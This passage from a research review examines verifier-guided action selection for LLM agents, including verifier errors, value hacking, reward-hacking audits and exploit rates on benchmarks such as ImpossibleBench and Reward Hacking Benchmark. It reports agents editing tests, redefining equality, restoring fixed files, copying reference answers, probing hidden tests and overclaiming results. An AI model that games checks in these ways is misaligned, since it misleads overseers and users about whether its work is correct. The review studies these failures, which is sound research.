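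Their explanation is the winner's curse. If only one candidate is right, the verifier's overestimate of the best-scoring wrong one grows with the number of candidates. They conclude that search stops helping when this overestimate exceeds the true difference in quality, at about

```
n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)
```

where Δ is the difference in quality and σ is the typical size of the verifier's errors. With Δ/σ = 2.33, the limit is 16 candidates. But the conclusion doesn't follow from their assumptions. If all the errors follow the same bell curve, the right candidate is still more likely to come first than any particular wrong one, so selection does at least as well as a random pick. If the losses with perplexity are real, they need errors that favour wrong answers. Perplexity could easily make such errors, since wrong reasoning can be very predictable.

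Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 cases in which a single attempt was right and the widest search was wrong. The wrong solution consistently scored higher. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but a search for high scores will usually find a higher score than a single attempt does, whether or not the answer it finds is right. A fair test would also include cases where search turned a wrong answer into a right one.

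Rewording the solutions gives a better test. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork as the verifier, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then had another model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. By this measure, 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but since accuracy had hardly improved in training, much of it probably came from content that the verifier overrated.

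With a different verifier, which checks for the first wrong step, the model learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistakes, so it scored 1.0.

Training puts far more pressure on a verifier than search does, because it changes the generator until the exploit is common. These problems were also so hard for the small model that it had few ways to raise its score without exploiting the verifier. But most generators often write empty opening sentences even without such training, so a search whose verifier only penalizes mistakes could select them at step after step. The repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues saw may have had a similar cause.

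### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these studies count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people read the reasoning. They counted a solution with the right answer as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, relied on an unjustified assumption, contained a calculation error or misunderstood a concept. In one example, a model assumed three values of a function without giving a reason and still reached the right answer.

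Generating more solutions did not remove these false positives. The gap between accuracy by answer and accuracy by reasoning persisted for best-of-n, Monte Carlo tree search and a form of beam search. False positives were more common on harder problems. They were also much more common under coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt has the right answer, than when a verifier chose one solution.

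This weakens the case against search in the scaling-flaws study. Repeated sampling probably solved some of the extra problems by luck, particularly the hard ones. The study's test for valid candidates also allowed 16 attempts to finish each one, so a candidate with a serious mistake could count as valid because one attempt happened to reach the right answer. The verifier may have been right to drop some of these candidates.

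A verifier that is an outcome value model is trained on whether final answers are correct, so it can learn to give high scores to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Verifiers that reject good work

An older experiment shows a failure that doesn't involve exploitation. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose a solution, check it and try again if the check failed, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with the same loop using an exact checker that told GPT-4 only whether its answer was right. The tasks were reaching 24 from four given numbers, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning how to stack blocks, including a version of the planning task with disguised action names.

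| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Exact checker | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% | 7% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% | 19% |
| Stacking blocks, disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring and the disguised planning task, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own answers, including right ones, and ended up with worse ones. The exact checker could not reject a right answer, and it helped even without useful feedback. When GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times with no memory of earlier attempts, the exact checker still raised accuracy to between 9% and 68%, depending on the task.

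GPT-4 is an old model, so these error rates are weak evidence about current verifiers. The type of error still matters when designing a search. A verifier that underrates every candidate equally does no harm in best-of-n, but it can ruin a loop that runs until the verifier accepts a candidate.

### What carries over to agents

The search most like an agent's keeps one partial solution and chooses its next step from several candidates. On mathematics problems, it did clearly better than a single attempt in the scaling-flaws study, and about as well as choosing among finished solutions in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. An agent's verifier also has to compare unfinished work, so it will probably have the same difficulty telling good candidates apart. It might also favour an agent's empty steps, such as listing the same directory again, because a command that changes nothing is unlikely to look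 wrong.

It is harder to judge from these experiments how errors build up over long runs. The scaling-flaws study capped solutions at 10 steps on GSM8K and 30 on MATH, while the Qwen agent with Kimi-K3 as its verifier averaged 34 turns, and many agents run longer.

These searches also received no outside observations, so their mistakes, like the wrong labels in the data-merging run, produced no error message. However, a mathematics program can easily return to any partial solution it has kept, while an agent usually has to repair a bad choice from its current state.

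## What happens when agents select every action?

Three teams have tested turn-level best-of-n on agents directly, by running the same generator on the same tasks with and without a verifier.

Zainullina and colleagues tested their agent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues to fix in open-source Python projects. They ran it ten times on each problem, with four candidates per turn. Their generator was a version of Qwen2.5-72B they had trained on successful runs, and their critic was a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In September 2026, Kang and colleagues at NVIDIA and KAIST tested TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work, on 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite. TMAX-9B judged its own candidates in some runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judged them in others. In November, Bhandari and colleagues ran 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench four times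 each, using two open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as verifiers.

### Success with and without a verifier

| Study | Generator | Verifier (candidates per turn) | Success without selection | Success with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zainullina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | Trained critic (4) | 16.2% | 26.8% |
| Zainullina and colleagues | GPT-4o | Same critic (4) | 22.0% | 27.2% |
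| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | TMAX-9B, comparing pairs (8) | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | GPT-5.6 Sol, reading a list (8) | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 (8) | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (8) | 47.5% | 52.2% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 (8) | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | K2-Horizon | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (8) | 73.3% | 76.1% |

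Selection raised the success rate in every row, though some of the gains are uncertain. When TMAX-9B judged its own candidates, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.7 to 10.2 percentage points.

A net gain means that having several candidates helped more than the verifier's errors hurt, but those errors can still be large. Kang and colleagues also had TMAX-9B choose from a list of eight candidates, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the agent succeeded only 51.0% of the time. The generator and the number of candidates were the same, so the weaker verifier's errors lowered success by about 17 points compared with the stronger verifier's. The full loss from TMAX-9B's errors was probably larger, because GPT-5.6 Sol makes mistakes too.

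Selection also let the agents solve a wider range of tasks. In Zainullina and colleagues' experiment, agents solved 60% of the problems at least once in 15 runs with selection, compared with 44% without it. On mathematics problems, beam search fell behind repeated sampling on this measure, perhaps because its solutions descended from the same few early steps. In the agent experiment, each run started from scratch, so the runs could still differ. The advantage of selection shrank as the number of runs grew.

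Bhandari and colleagues' agents produced between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many output tokens with selection as without it. The researchers describe their study as "more of a thought experiment rather than a practical approach".

### When extra candidates stop helping

Extra candidates help only if the verifier can tell them apart. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, going from four candidates to eight raised success from 64.6% to 68.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier. With TMAX-9B choosing from a list, success went from 49.3% to 51.0%, close to the 50.0% without selection. As a control, they drew eight candidates and ran the first one with a valid format. Success was 49.7%, so drawing more candidates had no benefit without a verifier.

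Zainullina and colleagues found that gains levelled off at eight candidates, which they attribute to the limits of their critic. Bhandari and colleagues' results also levelled off early. Two candidates did about as well as one. Going from four to eight raised the number of passing attempts from 189 to 207 out of 356 for Qwen with Kimi-K3, but the number fell slightly for the other three pairings, from 187 to 186, 278 to 275 and 277 to 271. These drops are small enough to be chance.

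Weak verifiers mostly still helped, but less than strong ones. Zainullina and colleagues trained critics of different sizes, and even the weakest, with 7 billion parameters, raised the success rate from 16.2% to 20.2%. The bell-curve model predicts this if a verifier's errors are large but unrelated to quality.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, found a case where more selection did harm. Their agent, a very small model with half a billion parameters, had to find and buy products in a simulated online shop. They widened a beam search from keeping two partial runs and expanding each in two ways to keeping eight and expanding each in eight ways. When the verifier was an outcome reward model, which learns to judge whether a whole run completed its task, success fell from 19.5% to 8.0%. With a verifier that had learned to estimate each action's chance of leading to success and how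 much progress it made, the same widening raised success from 30.5% to 62.5%.

The outcome model did not cause a similar fall on the other two sets of tasks or with a larger generator. It may have scored unfinished shopping runs inaccurately because it was trained on finished ones. The result shows that a wider search can make an agent much worse, but this took an unsuitable verifier and up to 64 candidates per step.

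### Long runs

If verifier errors compounded strongly, selection should help least, or even do harm, on the tasks that take the most turns. Kang and colleagues divided their tasks into three groups by how many commands the agent had needed without selection. They measured the gain from a distilled verifier, a copy of the generator trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements. In the longest group, where the agent typically needed about 20 to 64 commands, selection raised success by 11.1 points for a generator with 4 billion parameters (compared with an average of 5.1 over all tasks), 5.1 points for TMAX-9B (compared with 7.1) and 14.1 points for a generator with 27 billion parameters (compared with 5.1).

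Two of the three generators therefore gained more than average on long tasks. Each group had only about 30 tasks, so the differences are uncertain. Long tasks may also be harder, which would leave more room for improvement. The experiment capped runs at 64 steps, so it can't rule out problems in runs of several hundred turns. Within that limit, accumulated errors show no sign of cancelling the benefit.

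Another useful comparison is between choosing at every turn and choosing once at the end. Kang and colleagues had each generator act as its own verifier in both roles:

| Generator | No selection | Best of 3 finished runs | Best of 8 actions at every turn | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.8% | 34.7% | 41.5% | 39.8% |
| 9 billion | 50.0% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% |
| 27 billion | 71.1% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 77.6% |

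For the two larger models, a verifier that chose at every turn did about as well as one that chose only once. The comparison isn't exact, because the single choice was among three runs, while each choice at a turn was among eight commands. But if the harm from errors grew quickly with the number of choices, the results for choosing at every turn (fourth column) should be well below those for choosing once (third column).

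The last column helps test whether selection at every turn exploited the verifier's errors. For the 9-billion model, choosing among finished runs added 6.4 points after selection at every turn and 5.1 points without it. If the earlier selection had filled the runs with features the verifier overrates, the same verifier would have had trouble distinguishing the finished runs, because they would all have had those features. The final choice still helped, so the earlier choices had not used up what the verifier could contribute.

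One result suggests that verifiers may get worse later in a run. On stored trajectories from 21 tasks, the distilled verifier's top candidate matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% of the time in the first four turns, but only 54% of the time in turns 17 to 32. Both figures come from the same tasks, so differences between tasks probably don't explain the whole drop. The verifier may judge long histories less well. Or the candidates may become more alike, so the disagreements matter less. Agreement with a stronger model also doesn't show that the verifier's choice was right. If verifiers do get worse during a run, the error per turn rises, and the total loss can grow faster than the number of turns.

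### What the verifiers favour

Bhandari and colleagues compared each chosen command with the average of the candidates it was chosen from, which separates the verifier's biases from the generator's tendencies. Both verifiers favored commands that edited files, installed packages or ran tests, and selected against commands that only read files. They also favored longer commands that chained several operations.

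These preferences are stable, so they add up over a run. The agents took about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight. They also got stuck less often. In a sample of runs on 36 hard tasks, judged by a model, K2-Horizon repeated a failed action without changing its approach in 24% of runs without selection and about 8% with eight candidates. For Qwen, the rate fell from 42% to 24%.

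The verifiers' instructions encourage some of this. Bhandari and colleagues instruct their verifier to favor concrete, verifiable actions and to penalize repeated failures and early submissions. Kang and colleagues instruct theirs to prefer actions that change the state of the environment over actions that only produce more observations. A developer who writes such a prompt deliberately gives the verifier a stable bias, hoping it will be right more often than wrong.

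A preference for actions that run code soon helped in one run and hurt in another. In a task to set up a web server, all eight candidates wrote the next configuration file, but only three also checked the configuration. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picked one of those three. The check failed because of an ordering mistake from the previous turn, and the agent corrected it at once. In the data-merging run, a similar preference led Kimi-K3 to pick the script with the wrong labels. Running code soon helps when it exposes the fault, but in the data-merging run it exposed only a crash, not the wrong labels.

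Kang and colleagues describe a failure in which the verifier selected an edit when the agent should have investigated. The task was to write a program that replaces each name in a group of aliases with the alphabetically first one. For the group `build`, `compile` and `link`, that is `build`, but the worked example in the instructions used `compile`. The agent's program followed the rule, so it failed a test that the agent had copied from the example. Two of the eight candidate actions would have investigated the conflict. The verifier selected one that rewrote the program to match the example, even though its own assessment described the new logic as a guess that might be wrong. It gave the others lower scores because they didn't change the program. The final check followed the written rule, and the run failed one of twelve tests.

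Fewer turns are therefore not always a good sign. Zainullina and colleagues trained critics with different discount factors and found that those that discounted later success more heavily led to shorter runs and fewer solved problems. From reading the runs, the researchers found that critics that discounted less kept the agent from skipping important steps, such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix. A verifier can shorten a run by removing either pointless repetition or necessary checks, and a count of turns doesn't distinguish the two.

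### Value hacking

Critic scores rose on failed runs with both the Qwen agent and GPT-4o. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking, and it is the most direct sign of exploitation in these experiments. The critic still scored successful runs higher than failed ones on average, and the gap widened as the runs went on.

The winner's curse and a lasting weakness in the critic could each raise the scores of failed runs. So could real improvement, because a run can contain better actions and still fail. Bhandari and colleagues found some evidence of such improvement in their failed runs. A judge that didn't know which runs had failed found an average of 6.8 kinds of bad behaviour in Qwen's failed runs with selection, compared with 8.9 without it. For K2-Horizon, the numbers were 2.7 and 3.9.

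Another effect probably works in the opposite direction, so the observed rise may understate the inflation. Selection turns some failures into successes, probably on the easier problems. The problems that remain unsolved should then be harder on average and get lower scores.

To separate these causes, researchers would need a second verifier with different weaknesses, or would have to finish many runs from the same intermediate states and count the successes. The published curves alone can't distinguish the causes, but they do show that inflated scores and better results can occur together, since the Qwen agent's success rate rose by more than ten points in the same experiment. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic several times on the misleading runs the search finds, and expect that a critic trained this way could make use of more than eight candidates.

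### The reward-hacking audit

Value hacking fools the inner verifier. An agent could also fool the final check, and a verifier that rewards apparent progress might encourage this. Bhandari and colleagues therefore used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working as an agent, to judge whether any of the 2,300 passing attempts in their experiment involved reward hacking. The judge could search the full trajectory, the tests and the reference solution, and run commands before giving a verdict. It counted tampering with the tests or the reward file, copying the reference solution, and fetching the answer from outside, but not installing packages or reading documentation online.

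The judge labelled 17 of the 2,300 attempts as reward hacking:

| Candidates per turn | Passing attempts | Judged reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

With selection, the total was 13 of 1,870, or 0.7%. Seven of these cases occurred with Kimi-K3 as the verifier and six with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. No setting differed significantly from its baseline, and the number of cases didn't grow with the number of candidates.

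In most of the cases, the agent exploited something in the environment or a gap in the tests. In three runs, it was supposed to repair a security flaw but instead restored the fixed file from the project's version history. In three others, it made a program exit early to skip the code that crashed, and the test's memory check didn't catch this. The agent fetched an answer from outside in only four runs. In three of those, it downloaded the official OCaml compiler source code and copied its one-line fix, and two of those three runs had no verifier.

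The audit gives good evidence that reward hacking doesn't explain the higher pass rates. Qwen with Kimi-K3 and eight candidates passed 207 attempts, 38 more than Qwen alone, and the judge found no reward hacking in any of those 207.

The evidence that selection leaves the rate of reward hacking unchanged is weaker, because there were so few cases. Even if all the attempts were independent, a rough 95% interval for the rate with selection would run from about a quarter to a little over twice the baseline rate. A doubling would be hard to detect with only four cases in the baseline.

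The fourth run that fetched an answer from outside was on mteb-retrieve, the ambiguous retrieval task described earlier. It's the only documented case in this audit where the verifier's own choices led the agent to the shortcut. The verifier first picked a command to look for the benchmark's repository. It could have chosen differently at each of the next few turns, but it kept picking commands that led to the reference solution.

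Each choice in this sequence takes at most a small error to explain. Looking for the source code is a reasonable way to find out what an ambiguous task requires, and once the agent has found the repository, downloading and reading it looks like progress. The verifier's prompt instructed it to pick the candidate most likely to make genuine progress, but didn't specify where an answer may come from. The shortcut required several choices in a row, and the verifier could favour each one for the same reason. The likelihoods of these choices multiply, though the shortcut was rare under these conditions.

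### Failures outside the audit

The audit covers only passing attempts, because failed attempts earn no reward. It therefore excludes any run that satisfies the verifier but fails the final check, no matter how large the verifier's error. One example is the data-merging run, which Kimi-K3 chose to submit.

Such runs are far more common than reward hacking. With selection, 2,848 attempts produced 978 failures. In about 800 of those, the agent declared the task finished but its work failed the final check. In each case, the verifier had picked a candidate that submitted faulty work over one that didn't, unless all the candidates did. These are false positives, but they aren't all exploitation, and many were probably ordinary mistakes that neither model detected.

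If selection were exploiting the verifier more and more, a growing share of finished work should be wrong. The outcomes show how that share changed:

| Generator | Candidates per turn | Passed | Wrong submission | Other failures | Share of submissions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 22% |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 2.3% | 21% |
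| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 7.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 8.7% | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 10.3% | 39% |

Qwen's finished work became more reliable, while K2-Horizon's was wrong about one time in five with or without a verifier. K2-Horizon's gain came from finishing more often, mainly because it no longer ran out of context while still investigating.

With selection, Qwen also tested its own work better, but K2-Horizon did not. On the 36 hard tasks, the judge found that in 58% of Qwen's runs without selection, the agent relied on tests that would pass even if the code was wrong. With eight candidates, this fell to 41%. K2-Horizon's figure went from 18% to 23%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of runs in which the agent claimed more than its tests had shown fell from 69% to 50% for Qwen and went from 28% to 30% for K2-Horizon.

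K2-Horizon's results fit the earlier argument that a verifier removes visible errors and leaves the silent ones. Looping and running out of context are easy to see in a history, and both became much rarer. Wrong submissions, weak tests and overclaiming are harder to see, and none clearly improved. Qwen's results fit less well, because its silent errors became less common too. The difference may come from the gap in ability between generator and verifier. Kimi-K3, the verifier, passes about 88% of Terminal-Bench tasks by itself in public evaluations, so it can probably detect many of the mistakes made by Qwen, which passes 47.5%. It has less of an advantage over K2-Horizon, which passes 73.3%.

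The judge still found tests that could not fail in 47% of Qwen's failed runs with selection, down from 65% without it. When the history contains "all checks passed", the verifier has to notice that the checks were worthless, and it seems to have missed this in many of these runs.

The audit has other limits. The judge was a version of one of the two verifiers, so it may overlook the same shortcuts. It was also told that a failed attempt to fetch an answer doesn't count by itself, so the audit measures successful shortcuts, not the verifier's tendency to try them. Both verifiers were stronger than the generators they supervised, and the tests stopped at eight candidates, whereas overoptimization in single choices often began with dozens or hundreds. Kang and colleagues also tested weaker verifiers, including generators that judged themselves, but didn't check the passing runs from those tests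 for reward hacking.

### Judges that accept too much

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well multimodal models, which can read screenshots as well as text, judge an agent's work. The models judged about 1,300 recorded runs by web and desktop agents and tended to accept flawed work, which the paper calls agreement bias. GPT-4.1 recognized 90% of the successful runs but only 64% of the failed ones. The figures were 94% and 55% respectively for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 96% and 34% for a smaller Gemini model. GPT-5 recognized 86% of the successful runs and 78% of the failed ones, more failures than the other three. The models often wrote explanations that justified the agent's mistakes.

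Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict raised the share of failures it recognized on the web tasks only from 47% to 48%. Random errors would partly cancel in such a vote, so most of these errors must be ones that the model repeats. Kang and colleagues also saw no improvement when they sampled five judgements for each pair of commands instead of one. The agent's success rate fell from 57.1% to 53.4%, which may be due to chance, but averaging out random errors should have raised it. Stable errors like these add up in proportion to the length of a run.

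In best-of-n, a verifier's leniency matters most when one candidate action submits the work and the others continue to check it. A verifier that wrongly rates the work as finished will tend to favour submitting, which ends the run, so no later turn can correct the mistake.

Andrade and colleagues also had a verifier give an agent feedback during a task when something looked wrong. Giving feedback differs from selecting among candidates, but it depends on the same judgements. Feedback from an ordinary verifier raised success on the web tasks only from 45% to 46%. When the verifier had to describe what success would look like before seeing what the agent had done, the rate rose to 54%.

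In a two-part robot task, the ordinary verifier raised the share of attempts that completed at least one part from 68% to 78%, but the share that completed both fell from 24% to 16%. The verifier may have been rewarding partial progress, a proxy for success, at the expense of the whole task. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from a single task with a robot controller instead of a language model.

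The bias was worse when the agent was strong relative to its judge, whereas the best results for turn-level selection come from a strong model supervising a much weaker one. If an agent already runs on the strongest available model, there is no stronger verifier to use, so the 2-to-5-point gains that Kang and colleagues measured for self-judging generators are a better guide than the 18-point gain from GPT-5.6 Sol.

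### How accurate are judgements of single steps?

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge individual actions. It contains 1,000 runs by agents that used search engines, command lines and other tools. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. Labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final human labels on only 66.9 to 72.1% of steps. The annotators could see these models' labels, which would tend to increase their agreement with the models if it had any effect.

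Across the 20 models they tested, Fan and colleagues found a bias towards positive labels and particular difficulty in telling harmful steps from neutral ones. An agent often has to explore before it knows what to do, so a step that achieves nothing may still be sensible. A verifier that can't tell harmful steps from neutral ones may discourage useful investigation, as in the alias task, or let a harmful step through because it looks like exploration.

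Under the labelling rule, every later step that depends on a harmful step also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. A judge that misses a silent first error will therefore probably get the following steps wrong too. Verifiers in a real run face the same problem, because they tend to assess each new command by whether it fits with the work so far.

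An accuracy of about 70% doesn't directly measure how well a verifier selects, because in best-of-n it only has to rank candidates. But the benchmark is easier than the real task in one respect, because the models could read the complete run, including what happened after each step, while an inner verifier has to predict the result before the agent runs the command.

Verifiers' main weakness in terminal work seems to be predicting what a command will do. Kang and colleagues had another model review the cases where their distilled verifier disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found 1,810 clear mistakes. About two thirds were about what a command would do or whether it could run. In one case, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate command would stop every process whose command line mentioned that port, then start the server. Its own command line mentioned the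 port, so it could have killed itself before starting the server. The verifier praised this command for checking the port and scored it 7 out of 10, compared with 5 for the better alternative.

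## Does exploitation grow with longer tasks and more optimization?

Most research on task length tests agents with no verifier choosing among candidates at each turn. These agents can still exploit whatever grades their work, such as a test suite they can read. The experiments can therefore measure how often a generator produces exploits by itself and whether it does so more often in longer tasks, but not how much a verifier would add to that rate.

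More steps, more selection at each step and training that taught the exploit can all raise the number of exploits in a run. If a verifier always ranks exploits first, as in the earlier example, and each draw from the generator is an exploit with a small probability p, a run of T turns with n candidates per turn contains about

```
exploits per run ≈ T × n × p
```

A longer task raises T, more selection raises n, and training that rewarded exploits raises p. Doubling any of the three doubles the result, so an experiment that changes two at once can't separate their effects. If only T grows, exploits accumulate. They compound only if p also rises during the run.

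### Chained tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in a plain agent loop, so n was always 1. The tasks were processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. One task was to extract certain IDs from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention, and copied the answers in two calls. The benchmark counts this as an exploit whether or not the submitted answer is right.

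Thaman gave the models some steps as separate tasks and others in chains, where each step needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five and then levelled off.

A constant chance per step would produce a steady rise, without the jump or the levelling off. Thaman's explanation is that the agent can check its own work on the first four steps of each task family, but the grader scores the fifth on data the agent can't see. If so, the kind of step matters more than the number of steps. But chains of small, simple tasks, such as validating dates, showed a similar trend at lower rates, averaging 2.3% at length five. Those tasks have no obvious equivalent of the fifth step's hidden data, so part of the rise probably has another cause.

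The samples are too small to settle this. Thaman ran five chains per model at each length, or 65 across all 13 models, so an average of 8.1% represents about five chains. Some of the other percentages also look too precise for samples this small. DeepSeek-V3's reported rate on one task family is 0.4%, but a single exploit among the family's roughly 60 graded steps would be 1.7%.

A second comparison in the same benchmark has more data behind it. Each step has a standard and a hard version with the same available exploits. The hard version has more data, more decoys and tighter limits, and the median honest solution takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. If the chance of an exploit per call stayed the same, the extra calls alone would raise the exploit rate to the level in the last column:

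| Model | Standard version | Hard version | Expected from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the models that exploit most, the extra calls account for the whole increase, so the risk accumulates but doesn't compound. For the models that rarely exploit, the rate rises several times faster than the number of calls, so something about the hard versions made an exploit more likely on each call. Thaman suggests that a model turns to exploits when honest work becomes much harder than the shortcut. The calculation is rough because the 12 and 23 calls are medians across all models, and individual models may need more or fewer.

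### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation in much bigger jobs by having coding agents build 30 programs, from a JSON parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agents can see one set of tests, which check features one at a time, but not a second set that checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

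The agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every program size, but the gap grew as programs got larger. Its 90th percentile, the level that the worst tenth of runs reached or exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. That would add about 50 points between the smallest program and the largest. The relationship is loose, since program size explained only 21% of the variation.

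The longer programs also had fewer visible tests per line, so this result doesn't establish that exploitation grows with the number of steps. Programs under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines, or one test per 96 lines. Those over 25,000 lines averaged 54 tests for about 45,600 lines, or one per 844. A test suite with fewer tests per line accepts more wrong programs, whatever the length of the task.

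Most of the gap isn't deliberate cheating either. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information about joined tables. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a natural result of working towards tests of single features, but it could also mean that combining the features is hard. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that reading, and on several tasks the gap barely changed when agents could also see tests of combined features. In both cases, the agent tells the user that all tests pass, and the program doesn't work.

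### Repeated attempts

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks whose tests were changed to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting 3 where the instructions imply 2. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

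Zhong and colleagues compared agents that could submit only once with agents that could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed after each attempt. On tasks based on SWE-bench, repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. They also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

If submissions were independent and each had a 33% chance of cheating, the rate over ten submissions would be 98%. The small rise shows that submissions in the same run are far from independent. It suggests that a model that cheats on a given task usually does so by its first submission, and that a model that hasn't cheated by then seldom starts. However, the agents could also run the tests themselves before submitting, so even the single-submission runs probably included many private retries. The experiment tests only the effect of extra official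 submissions. It does not select among candidates or change the training.

An agent can also use repeated submissions as part of an exploit. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the evaluator METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. An agent limited to one submission could not have used what it learned this way.

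Agents seem to cheat partly because they have no other way to end the task. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This could matter for step-by-step selection, because a verifier that gives higher scores to visible progress might rank a request for help last.

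Harder tasks brought less cheating in this benchmark but more in Thaman's experiments, which made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. An impossible task has no honest solution, so a more complicated codebase mainly makes the cheat harder to build. Both results fit the idea that the exploit rate depends on how much easier the exploit is than the honest solution. If so, a longer task raises the rate only if it widens that difference.

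### Training that rewards the set-up

The largest contrast in Thaman's benchmark is between DeepSeek-V3, which exploited in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which exploited in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Both ran the same tasks in the same loop, with the same number of steps and candidates, so the difference has to come from p. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models' whole later training differed.

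Exploit rates in OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, rising from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also had some reinforcement learning, and neither exploited at all on the standard tasks, so what the training rewarded may matter more than the training method. Thaman also found that exploit rates climbed faster with chain length in the models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, as the formula predicts, because a larger p makes each extra step raise the exploit rate more.

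Rogero describes an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3 over the course of its training. When human instructions conflicted with what o3 believed the grading program would reward, it favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

Training can also teach exploits that take several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high score. In the paper's main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The first step earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. The second earned a reward for the share of those tests that the program passed.

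Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 in the first step, and the program then earns 0.6 with the thorough tests and 1.0 with the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the sum of both rewards:

```
ordinary training:  thorough = 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5    trivial = 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9
MONA:               thorough = 0.9                trivial = 0.9
```

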